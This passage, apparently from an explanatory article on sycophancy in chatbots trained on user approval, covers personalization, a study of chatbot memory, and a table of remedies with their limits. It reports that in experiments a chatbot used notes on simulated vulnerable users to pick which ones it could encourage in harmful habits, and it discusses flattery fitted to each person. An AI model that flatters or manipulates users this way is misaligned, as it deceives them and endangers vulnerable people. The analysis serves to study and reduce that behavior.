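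Personalization can also make flattery more effective. A chatbot that adapts to one person's approval may learn which beliefs that person likes to have confirmed and which criticisms make them leave. In the experiments with simulated vulnerable users, the chatbot used notes about each user to identify which ones it could encourage in harmful habits.

Kirk and colleagues tested a milder form of personalization by letting some of the chatbots use each person's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without access. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, but it did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious. This is reassuring about memory alone over a month, but the researchers did not train the chatbots on each person's approval,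 which is more dangerous.

A company could let people choose how warm or brief a chatbot is while holding it to the same standard on facts and risks for every user. Someone could then ask for a gentle tone without getting weaker warnings about their medication. Training does not cleanly separate a chatbot's tone from its tendency to agree with users, so the company would still need to test each style for sycophancy.

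### What each remedy leaves unsolved

| Remedy | Fault it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each person's ratings | Heavy users' extra influence | People who never rate, and momentary approval |
| Inverse-probability weights | Known differences in how often people use the product or rate it | People who never rate, unknown reasons for rating, and noisy results |
| Representative panel | Missing and unequal voices | Immediate reactions in an artificial setting |
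| Public input on rules | Missing voices, and the pull of a pleasing reply | The gap between a rule and the model's behavior |
| Rewarding agreement | One group outvoting another | Flattery that every group enjoys, and bland answers |
| Ratings after the outcome | Approval based on missing information | Errors that users never discover, and unequal response rates |
| Small reward weights or filtering | Excessive optimization of a flawed signal | Gradual drift over many rounds |
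| Standards with release tests | Known failures that users like | Failures that the tests do not cover |
| Personalization | One group's taste shaping everyone's answers | Flattery fitted to each person |
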